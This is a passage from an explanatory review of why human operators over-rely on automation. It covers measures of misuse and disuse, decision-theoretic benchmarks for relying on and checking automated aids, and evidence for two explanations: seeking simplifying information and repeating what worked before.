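# Why human operators over-rely on automation: seeking simplifying information and repeating what worked before

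## What over-reliance on automation is and how it is measured

People often rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this over-reliance on automation. Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An explanation of over-reliance also has to allow for the opposite failure, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

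A driver with steering assistance faces a small, continuous version of this problem. In the usual design, the driver and an electric motor turn the same steering wheel. The motor pushes harder the further the car strays from the controller's computed path (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020, *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*). The driver feels this push and can overcome it with enough force.

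Suppose this car enters roadworks where the old lane markings still show beside the new ones, and the motor begins to pull gently to the left. The driver can go along with the pull, resist it, or look harder at the road to work out which markings the system is following. Going along with a wrong pull may take the car into the cones, resisting a correct one takes it off its correct path, and looking harder at the markings takes attention from the traffic. The driver faces the same choice again a few seconds later.

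### Shared control, trust and reliance

Engineers often write this division of labour as a weighted sum:

u = λu_a + (1 − λ)u_d

Here u_a is the automation's command, u_d is the driver's, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the automation's share of authority. If the automation calls for 10 degrees of steering, the driver calls for none and λ is 0.7, the wheels turn 7 degrees. The formula fits steer-by-wire cars, in which no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels and a computer can blend the two commands. With an ordinary steering column, it only illustrates how much of the torque comes from the driver and how much from the automation. In a steer-by-wire car the automation can have final authority, and a driver who cannot overrule it has less choice about whether to rely on it.

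Sheridan and Verplank defined shared control in 1978 as human and machine working on the same task at the same time. In traded control they work on the same task at different times, as when a driver switches on a commercial autopilot and later takes the wheel back. In supervisory control the person gives high-level commands, such as a goal, and an automated routine carries them out. Researchers use the term "shared control" loosely. For example, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 robotics papers on shared control or shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024 and counted 12 cases of traded control and 14 of supervisory control among the approaches. Marcano and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from Abbink and colleagues, which requires human and machine to act continuously on the same specific task and so excludes systems that only warn.

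Many experiments on over-reliance use an advisory aid, a system that recommends something and leaves the action to the person. Applying their results to a driver with a hand on a moving wheel requires inference. Researchers also dispute whether shared or traded control leaves people better placed to step in.

Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task or decision to the automation. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it or engaging it is more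 trouble than it is worth. People may also rely on automation they don't trust much. For example, a driver who thinks poorly of the steering assistance may still let it steer while looking for a parking ticket.

Some definitions of over-reliance mix the behaviour with its cause. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as an action, not a feeling, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce workload or explore what it can do. Yet it also reports that definitions generally agree that over-reliance comes from misaligned trust or expectations. Including that point in the definition would assume that misplaced trust is the cause, which experiments should test. It is safer to define over-reliance by what the operator does and how good the alternatives were.

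The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". They use a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines two visible forms of misuse. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In the roadworks, a driver who misses a closed lane because no alert sounded makes an omission error. A driver who lets the motor steer toward the old markings, with the new ones in plain view, makes a commission error.

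### Two benchmarks

These terms only have meaning relative to a benchmark for how much reliance would have been right. Operators decide whose judgement to follow and whether to check it first, so two benchmarks are useful, one for each decision.

The benchmark for choosing between an automated aid's judgment and one's own is expected payoff. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe a rational decision maker who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and ignores it otherwise. Misuse is relying on the aid when this rule favours ignoring it, and disuse is the reverse. For example, if a person working alone is right in 80 cases of 100, the aid is right in 90, all errors are equally serious and nothing indicates which cases the aid will get wrong, the person should follow the aid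 every time, including the ten times it is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a measurable quantity. They count only the cases in which person and AI disagree, since agreement leaves nothing to choose. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases:

γ = Pr[final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer]

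The benchmark is the reliance level of an ideal decision maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their own reliance level, γ, is above this benchmark and under-relies if it is below.

The second decision, whether to check, needs a different calculation. Let r be the automation's reliability, the proportion of cases in which it is right. Let d be the chance that a check catches an error in time, L the loss that catching it averts, and c the cost of checking. A check brings a benefit only if the automation is wrong and the check catches it, so it pays when

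(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose d = 0.9, L = 100 and c = 3, with L and c in the same unit. If the automation is right 95 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5. This exceeds 3, so the operator should check. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9, so checking is not worthwhile. The two sides are equal at r = 1 − 3/90, or about 96.7 per cent. An operator who never checks is over-relying on the first machine but behaving sensibly with the second, though an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

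The other terms matter as much as reliability. If the loss rises tenfold, to 1,000, checking is worthwhile even at 99 per cent reliability, because 9 exceeds 3. If the loss stays at 100 but the check comes so late that d falls to 0.5, checking stops being worthwhile even at 95 per cent, because 2.5 is less than 3. Timing matters in the steering example because a driver who notices the wrong pull only once the car is in the cones gains little by noticing.

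The calculation treats r as known, but an operator usually has to guess it, and the relevant value is the automation's reliability in the present situation. Steering assistance that is right 99 per cent of the time over a year may be right far less often in roadworks. The calculation also ignores what a check teaches the operator about later cases, which can make checking worthwhile even when it would not be for the present case alone. It does not measure how often real operators decide sensibly whether to check.

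### What the usual measures record

Experimenters rarely know all the quantities in either benchmark, so they use measures that are easier to obtain. For traded control, they can measure the share of time that the operator keeps the automation engaged. This is easy to log and records real behaviour, but it doesn't capture what the operator does in the meantime. One driver may watch the road closely with the autopilot on while another reads messages, and the log is the same for both. The measure is of little use in shared control, because the assistance is on throughout. An experimenter can instead record how hard the driver pushes against the motor, but a light touch may mean either that the driver has given up steering or that the driver and motor are steering along the same path. Lee and See note that reliance is often graded and that treating it as on or off is a simplification.

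For advisory aids, researchers most often count agreement with wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, uses the common definitions of over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Dzindolet and colleagues used a similar measure in an experiment where participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An aid answered first and was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants erred on 27 per cent of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13 per cent of those where it was right. The researchers concluded that participants were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it.

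That conclusion does not follow by the payoff benchmark, because anyone who gives an aid any weight will tend to err more often where the aid errs. The gap between 27 and 13 per cent is good evidence that the aid influenced people, but it cannot show that it influenced them too much. The person from the earlier example, who rightly follows a better aid every time, accepts all ten of its wrong answers and would score the highest possible rate of over-reliance.

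The same research group used a more telling measure in other experiments, where participants saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, participants could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. They knew which option was better and could expect to earn less by rejecting it, so it is hard to avoid calling this under-reliance, at least for that one choice.

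Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction in how researchers usually measure over-reliance. In many studies, a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers count errors in the usual way, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, so they diagnose over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by dividing the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

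A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, that the AI is right in 70 of them, and that a careful reader of the case details could always tell which. The ideal reliance level is 70 per cent. A person who follows the AI in 70 cases picked at random matches that level but gets only 58 cases right: 49 by following the AI when it is right, and 9 by overruling it when it is wrong. Always following the AI would have given 70. The conventional measure would count the 21 pieces of wrong advice this person accepted as over-reliance, although the person relies on the AI the right amount overall and fails only to tell when it is right.

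The method is awkward to apply to shared control because it needs the person's own answer from before the advice arrived. With a diagnosis or a slide, the experimenter can ask for that answer first. A driver halfway round a bend can't report how they would have steered without the motor, though an unassisted run through the same bend in a simulator might serve as a rough substitute.

Another approach is to record what information people look up. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, measures how accuracy changes with the chatbot's correctness, whether participants give the chatbot's answer regardless of its correctness, and how they check facts, including how many web addresses they visit before answering. Lookup records come closest to the second benchmark because they concern the decision to check. However, a low count can't be interpreted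 without c, d and L, and the records don't show how people used the sources they opened. A person can look at evidence that contradicts the automation and follow the automation anyway, or can look up something that makes the choice feel easier without testing the automation.

Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure of over-reliance to use, but the least closely tied to behaviour. Skitka's experiment measured behaviour directly. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. On average, participants with the aid missed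 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

From a questionnaire alone, researchers would have expected participants to rely on the aid too little. The aid was 94 per cent reliable, but participants estimated about 81 or 82 per cent, which meant they thought it failed about three times as often as it did. That should have made checking seem three times as worthwhile, but they either did not check or checked and followed the aid anyway.

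Total scores would also be a misleading measure of over-reliance. The group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. But this comparison doesn't show whether participants relied on the aid too much, because they also had the gauges and could have used both. Neglecting the gauges didn't help them on the joystick task either, where the two groups did not differ significantly. The participants were students with ten minutes of practice, and pilots might have divided their attention differently.

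Research on shared control offers limited evidence about over-reliance. In the papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, the most common measure was a workload questionnaire, followed by measures such as tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. Engineers can use these to judge how well the person and the robot work together, but not whether the person would have noticed the robot going wrong. The samples were also small. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was ten.

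### Four explanations

Even a good measurement of over-reliance does not show what caused it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes three ways operators choose wrongly: they may not recognise that both an automated and a manual option exist, may misjudge the value of each, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Four explanations of over-reliance have enough evidence to compare. The first is that operators prefer simplifying information, such as an automated recommendation, which makes the present choice easier whether or not it tests the automation. The second is that they repeat what worked before, so after a run of successes they keep using the automation even when something else would serve them better. The third is that they trust the automation too much because they believe it is more capable than it is. The fourth is that they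 are sensibly avoiding checks that are often not worth the effort, in which case some of what observers call over-reliance is not over-reliance.

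## The view that operators choose information that makes the decision simpler

In Skitka's simulated flight task, participants working without the aid had to check four gauges repeatedly while steering and remember which button went with which reading. The aid offered a single message instead. According to the simplicity view, people act on such a message because it makes the choice easy.

The task presents many cues, each of them uncertain or tedious to read, and the automation offers one summary of them, usually a recommended action. Reading the summary puts one option clearly ahead with almost no effort. People tend to stop looking for information when a choice seems settled, so the operator leaves the other cues unread, including any gauge reading that would have contradicted the summary. Accepting the summary works when it is right, and when it is wrong, the operator may never find out,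 or may find out too late to connect the bad result with it.

Skitka developed this account with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. They treat automated aids as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives a good answer with little effort but causes errors in cases it doesn't fit. The same shortcut can produce both omission and commission errors, because operators can also take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing needs attention. Skitka calls the hypothesis "short-circuited analysis", meaning that people act before they look for anything that would confirm or contradict the aid. Alternatively, they may notice the contrary evidence and discount it. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters have to record what people look up or show them both confirming and contradictory evidence.

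In *Automated decision aids* (2022), Strickland, Boag and colleagues studied the step at which the summary settles the choice. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence building up for each option until one option reaches a threshold. The study found that people added the advice of highly reliable aids directly to this running total. People who trusted the aid more did this more, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show that people rely on the advice because they like simplicity.

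*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the most striking evidence for the shortcut, from five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the advice was available, "I don't know" responses fell from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Participants' confidence nearly doubled. The effect appeared whether people asked for the advice or it was simply on the screen.

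Saving effort does not easily explain this result, because saying "I don't know" takes about as little effort as copying the AI's answer. Participants moved from one easy response to another that settled the question. They may also have believed that the AI was right, in which case misplaced trust would be the cause. Because the researchers picked questions that the AI got wrong, the fall in accuracy can't show how well copying the AI would serve people on ordinary questions.

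Skitka's participants rated the task equally difficult, and reported trying equally hard, whether or not they had the aid. This result fits the account less well, because participants with the aid should have found the task easier if its messages made the task simpler. It is weak evidence against the account, though, since using the joystick took most of their attention and the effort questions measured how hard they had tried to improve rather than how much work each event took.

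### Simplifying information and exploration

Looking for simplifying information is easy to confuse with exploration, because both involve seeking information under uncertainty. Suppose the driver approaching roadworks has a dashboard icon that turns green when the steering controller has found a lane, whether the controller is following the old markings or the new ones. Glancing at the icon makes it easier for the driver to go along with the steering, but it does not test whether the controller is following the right markings.

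On an empty stretch where both sets of markings are visible, the driver could instead relax their grip for a second, ready to correct, and see which set the motor follows. This makes the moment harder and slightly riskier, but the driver will know what to expect at later roadworks.

The value of the test depends on how many roadworks the driver will meet later. Suppose the test involves 3 units of effort and risk, the driver thinks there is a one in five chance that the controller follows old markings, and knowing this would save 5 units at each later set of roadworks. With ten sets ahead, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 × 5 = 10, so the driver should make the test. With only one, it is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the driver should not. A driver who only wants to make the present choice easier looks at the icon in both cases.

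Verification differs from both because it can correct the present choice. The driver verifies by looking hard at the road to see which markings the motor is following now. A single action can serve all three purposes. A gauge reading, for example, can settle a doubt, test the aid and teach the operator about it. To identify the motive, an experimenter needs cases where the purposes conflict, such as a problem whose answer the operator already knows. Consulting the aid cannot make that choice easier, but it is a good way to learn how accurate the aid is.

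### When it makes sense to stop looking

People have to stop looking for information at some point, so stopping early is a fault only if stopping later would have been better. Acharya, Howes, Baber and Marshall, in *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), modelled the use of automation as a sequence of decisions. On their approach, an operator who doubts a recommendation decides not only whether to accept it but also how best to use it, including how much other information to collect. They modelled search and decision strategies at different levels of reliability and concluded that it makes sense to adapt the strategy to how reliable the information is.

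To see why, suppose an aid signals that a pump has failed. Before the signal, the pump was equally likely to have failed or not. The operator can also read two gauges, each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The operator loses 3 units for each reading and 100 for a wrong decision.

If an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time reports a failure, the odds of a failure are 7 to 3. A gauge that contradicts the aid changes the odds to 7 to 12, so the operator should change their mind. Reading one gauge raises the chance of a correct decision from 70 to 80 per cent. This improvement is worth 10 units, and reading the gauge costs 3.

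If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of a failure. One contrary gauge reduces them to 9 to 4, so only two contrary gauges would change the decision. Being ready to read both raises the chance of a correct decision from 90 to 92.8 per cent, which is worth 2.8 units. The operator reads the second gauge only when the first contradicts the aid, but still gives up an average of 3.78 units to read them. The best strategy is therefore to accept the aid's report at once.

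An operator who likes short messages would accept the report from either aid, so an observer cannot infer someone's motive from seeing them accept the better aid's report without checking. To support the simplicity view, researchers need to find people who stop searching too early with a poor aid, or who keep searching the same way when the aid's reliability changes.

This model takes the aid's reliability as known, but people can often learn it only by using the aid. *Metacognitive Bandits*, by Kumar, Patel and colleagues, models this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose payoffs a person learns by trying them. The options are answering alone and asking an AI for advice. The bandit model is "metacognitive" because the person also estimates their own chance of being right on the current problem. They learn about their own accuracy in every round, but about the AI's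 accuracy only in rounds when they ask.

The person in the model compares optimistic estimates of the two options. In the simulations, this meant a figure that the person believed the true accuracy had only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. The probability of asking for advice is then

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_AI − c − U_self)/τ))

Here U_AI and U_self are the optimistic estimates for the AI and the person, c is the penalty for asking, and τ controls how often the person chooses the option that looks worse. An unfamiliar option has a high optimistic estimate because its accuracy could fall anywhere in a wide range, and this gives the person a reason to explore it.

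Suppose someone is right about 70 per cent of the time and initially thinks the AI's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The optimistic estimate for the AI is 0.90, or 0.80 after subtracting the penalty of 0.1 that Kumar and colleagues used. This is above the person's own 0.70, so they will probably ask the AI. If its first answer is wrong, the estimate drops to 0.68, or 0.58 after the penalty, and the person will probably work alone in the next round. While they work alone, they learn nothing that could raise the estimate again. Even an AI that is right 81 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of starting with an error.

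Kumar and colleagues compared their simulations with an experiment of 240 trials. Participants watched moving dots for half a second, said whether the dots were drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They could then ask for a simulated AI's answer before giving their final one. Their first answers were right 69 per cent of the time, and the AI's were right 81 per cent of the time. Even so, participants asked for advice less as the experiment went on, and some stopped asking after a few trials. The simulated participants behaved similarly, though the researchers compared only the general patterns and did not fit the model to the data.

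People asked for advice more often when they felt unsure. They may have asked when the choice felt hard rather than when advice would have helped most. On the easier trials the AI was right 93 per cent of the time and participants 78 per cent, a gap of 15 points. On the harder trials the figures were 69 and 61 per cent, a gap of 8 points, so on average people had more to gain from advice on the easier trials. The comparison is rough, because a person can feel unsure on an easy trial. Confident answers were also more often correct, so asking when unsure could still be a sensible use of advice.

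The bandit model explains under-reliance better than over-reliance, because people who stop asking the AI miss the evidence in its favour, whereas people who keep asking should discover its faults. But participants in the experiment found out after every trial whether their final answer was right. An operator who accepts a message and moves on often gets no such feedback, and without it can learn how good the automation is only by checking it. Operators who habitually stop at the summary don't make those checks, so they miss the experience that would correct the habit.

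### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts pursuing a goal and reducing uncertainty on a single scale. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, illustrate it with a driver who plans to overtake but does not know whether a car is coming up behind in the next lane. Pulling out would bring the driver closer to the goal. Checking the mirror brings no progress, but it removes the doubt and so may allow the driver to overtake safely. According to the theory, both kinds of benefit count in the same unit, and people choose the plan with the highest total:

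value of a plan = expected closeness to preferred outcomes + expected change in beliefs

In the theory, expected free energy is the negative of this sum, so people minimise it. The second term of the sum is large when the driver is unsure and the observation would be clear. A driver learns little from looking in the mirror if they already know that the lane is empty, or if it is too dark to see.

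Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, apply the theory to people working with robots. Users can't observe a machine's inner workings, so they have to infer them from its behaviour. Schoeller and colleagues describe trust as confidence in one's predictions of what the machine will do. A driver who is very confident about the steering assistance expects to learn little by watching it, and so has less reason to look. If that confidence is mistaken, the driver will over-rely on the assistance even without a preference for simple information.

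For this reason, active inference gives the simplicity view less support than it may seem to. Both say that people reduce uncertainty, but nothing in the sum above rewards a choice for merely feeling settled or penalizes mental effort. Suppose a driver knows that the dashboard icon is green whichever markings the controller follows. The driver learns nothing about the markings from the icon and so, according to active inference, should look at the road instead. If the driver still prefers the icon, that would be evidence for the simplicity view and against active inference in this form.

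### Preference for simplicity or avoidance of effort

If the fuller information took no effort to get and read, a person who was only avoiding effort would use it, while a person who prefers simplicity would still choose the summary. Most experiments cannot separate these two motives, because the simpler information also takes less work.

Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had participants collect evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. In training, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once free to choose, they collected less evidence than the training had required, and they also used the aid less. This looks more like saving effort, or growing confidence in their own judgement, than like seeking a simpler basis for their decisions,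 because someone who wanted a summary in order to avoid the evidence would have kept using the aid. Participants still did better than on trials without the aid.

If people use automation to make hard decisions simpler, they should use it more as decisions get harder. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested this in three experiments where people chose when to switch the automation on. In a warehouse-management task, raising the difficulty did not change how much people used it. In a task of detecting hostile ships, how much they used it differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In a third experiment with the same ship task, their use depended on how demanding they found the work. These results are modest support for the view at best, because a demanding task is more tiring as well as more complicated.

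Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied effort while keeping the information the same. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

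Workers who had to type in the right value whenever they disagreed with the AI made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. Both groups saw the same tables and suggestions, so a preference for simpler information can't explain the difference. But the workers who had to type in values also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent against 66. That gap disappeared in a regression controlling for other characteristics. The extra work increased over-reliance as researchers usually count it, but didn't make the decisions worse overall.

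The kinds of error workers caught are more suggestive. They caught 82 per cent of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of each screen. Workers would show this pattern if they compared the figure with the table and then stopped, but also if they read the definitions and did not understand them, which would not reflect a preference for simplicity. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, which fits lack of knowledge better than lack of effort, though many workers may have thought the bonus too small or out of reach. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

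Motivation seems to matter across studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people favouring automated recommendations too much and four that did not. All four studies that did not find this used experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. The survey concludes that many participants may have had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. This possible lack of effort makes laboratory results a doubtful guide to how pilots or plant operators behave.

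### Counting the same evidence twice

A summary can mislead even a person who has looked at all the evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks a fracture is as likely as not until a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. An AI examines the same shadow and also reports 3 to 1. The report adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 75 per cent. A radiologist who treats the report as an independent opinion multiplies the two odds to get 9 to 1 and becomes 90 per cent sure. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In a sense it simplifies the decision, because the radiologist doesn't have to work out what the AI based its answer on.

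In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues show that advice harms decisions when the cost of using it badly exceeds the value of the new information in it. The same researchers added an analysis of real decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which Zewe (2026) reported for MIT News in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. In their model, a person who neglects the overlap adds up two amounts of evidence:

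total evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

The weight β is 1 when the person takes the AI's evidence at face value and less than 1 when they discount it. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2, a sufficiently weak AI makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. This threshold is one half at full weight and three quarters at half weight, so some distrust of the AI protects people who count the shared evidence twice.

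The loss of accuracy in this model is small. Suppose a person is right 76 per cent of the time alone, an AI is right 65 per cent of the time, and the person already has nine tenths of the AI's evidence. By the formula in Kong and colleagues, a person who adds the AI's evidence at full weight is right about 75 per cent of the time. Double-counting mostly makes people surer of what they already believed and changes relatively few decisions. WebWire's copy of the MIT press release overstates the loss when it says that the person and AI together do worse than either alone. In the model, their joint accuracy can fall below the better one's accuracy but not below both.

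Kong and colleagues then reanalysed ChatBench, a data set of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from one of two AI models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent alone to 82.4 per cent with AI.

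The results give little support to double-counting as a cause of over-reliance. The data showed that workers did not ignore the overlap completely, but not how far they allowed for it. The overlap was also small, about 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. Workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the appropriate weight (β = 0.285), and at that weight double-counting can do harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86 per cent. The workers' main mistake with GPT-4o was relying on it too little. GPT-4o scored 88.4 per cent on its own, while the workers who used it scored 85.1 per cent. Neglecting the overlap may matter more when the person and the AI use the same information, as when a driver and a lane-keeping camera both rely on road markings, but the study did not test this.

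### The objection that a good summary is efficient

One reply to the simplicity view is that people are right to use a good summary. If a message already contains everything the gauges could add, reading them is wasted work, and the pump operator with the 90 per cent aid does best by not reading them. Much of what looks like a weakness for simple information may be a reasonable use of time.

The reply is correct about many cases, but average performance can stay much the same while people miss more of the serious mistakes. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study of 416 people by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions, either alone or with an AI assistant. They were right 62.5 per cent of the time alone, and 61.7 or 64.5 per cent with help, depending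 on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, the share of errors that people caught fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The assistants did no harm overall if all mistakes are equally serious, but if missing an unsafe action is much worse than raising a false alarm, they made people worse at the most important part of the job.

Operators who use a summary efficiently also have to adjust to the circumstances, such as how serious an error would be. Marcoccia and colleagues found that when participants were paid for accuracy and penalised for errors, they sought and followed the AI's advice less and said "I don't know" more often. But they still said it far less than people who had no AI. This remaining difference could reflect either a preference for a settled answer or a belief that the AI was probably right.

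An experiment could separate a preference for simple information from a wish to avoid effort by offering two displays that take equally long to read. One would give a plain verdict, and the other would give messier information that predicts the right answer better. Participants would know how accurate each display was and would lose money for errors, so anyone who kept choosing the verdict would be giving up money for simplicity itself. None of the experiments described here offered that choice, so the evidence that people avoid effort is considerably stronger than the evidence that they prefer simple information for its own sake.

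## The view that operators repeat what worked before

An operator may leave a gauge unread because leaving it unread has always worked. Similarly, a driver who has used steering assistance for a year has felt it take thousands of bends correctly. Each time, going along with it took less effort than resisting it, and nothing bad happened. According to the repetition view, this history explains why the driver still goes along with the system when it pulls the wrong way in the roadworks. On this view, the driver's choice depends on how earlier choices turned out, not on how simple the information looks now.

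The strongest argument for this view is that most automation is right nearly all the time, so operators experience long runs of success. Each success also rewards them for skipping steps such as looking at the road. This can happen even if they have no preference for short messages. The view also explains why experience offers little protection against over-reliance, since the most experienced operators often have the longest runs of success.

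"Repeating what worked" can refer to three processes. People may learn from reward, choosing the automation more often because it has worked well. They may repeat a choice simply because they made it last time, regardless of the result. Or they may fall back on a well-practised response when they have no time to consider another. After a serious failure, someone who learns from reward should abandon the automation, someone who merely repeats their last choice will keep using it, and someone acting from habit will keep using it mainly when rushed.

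### Learning from reward

Psychologists often describe learning from reward with a simple rule:

Q := Q + a(R − Q)

Here Q is the person's learned estimate of the value of relying on the automation, R is the latest payoff, and a is the learning rate, which is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.2, each new payoff moves Q a fifth of the way towards R.

Suppose relying on the automation gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.95 and −30 with probability 0.05. The average reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55. Manual control always gives 0.2, so the operator should choose it. But suppose operators first use the automation ten times, perhaps in training. About 60 per cent of them will see no failure (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With a = 0.2 and Q starting at 0, their learned value is 0.2 after one success, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. They keep relying on the automation, although each use yields on average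 0.75 less than manual control.

One failure then lowers Q from 0.89 to about −5.3, far below the value of manual control. Raising it back above 0.2 would take ten successes in a row with the automation, which the operator can't have while working manually. Reward learning alone therefore predicts that operators will over-rely on automation until its first failure and avoid it afterwards. If an operator keeps relying on it after a severe failure, something else must be the cause.

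A slower learning rate doesn't remove this problem. With a = 0.02, Q stays above 0.2 after a single failure only if the operator has first had 84 successes in a row, which only about 1 per cent of operators would. Someone who learns this slowly also averages over many uses, and so should eventually find out that relying on the automation loses.

Over-reliance also lasts longer when failures are rarer than in the example. If the automation fails once in 1,000 uses, 37 per cent of operators will get through 1,000 uses without seeing a failure. It also lasts longer when the harm from a failure appears later or falls on someone else. The rule depends on the payoffs an operator experiences, and the operator experiences such a failure as another success.

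### Rare failures and learned carelessness

Psychologists study this kind of learning as "decisions from experience", in which people learn the odds by choosing instead of reading a description of them. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the usual method, in which people see two buttons on a screen, each with unknown payoffs, and every click draws one payoff. In one version, people earn the payoff from each click and also learn about that button from it, much as operators do when they use automation. In a second version, they also see what the other button would have paid. Shared control can resemble this second version, because a driver who resists the motor still feels which way it is pushing, whereas a driver who has switched off an autopilot gets no such information.

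In these experiments, people tend to choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) lists this among the most robust findings in the field, and contrasts it with one-off choices from a description, where people tend to give rare events too much weight. For example, when people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they favour the gamble.

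Operators seem to repeat what worked before partly because they rely on small samples of their own experience. If automation fails 5 per cent of the time, an operator who thinks back to five past uses at random has a 77 per cent chance of recalling no failure. Reliance on small samples could explain why an operator who has seen the automation fail may soon return to it, which the learning rule can't explain. The failure would influence the choice only when the operator recalled it.

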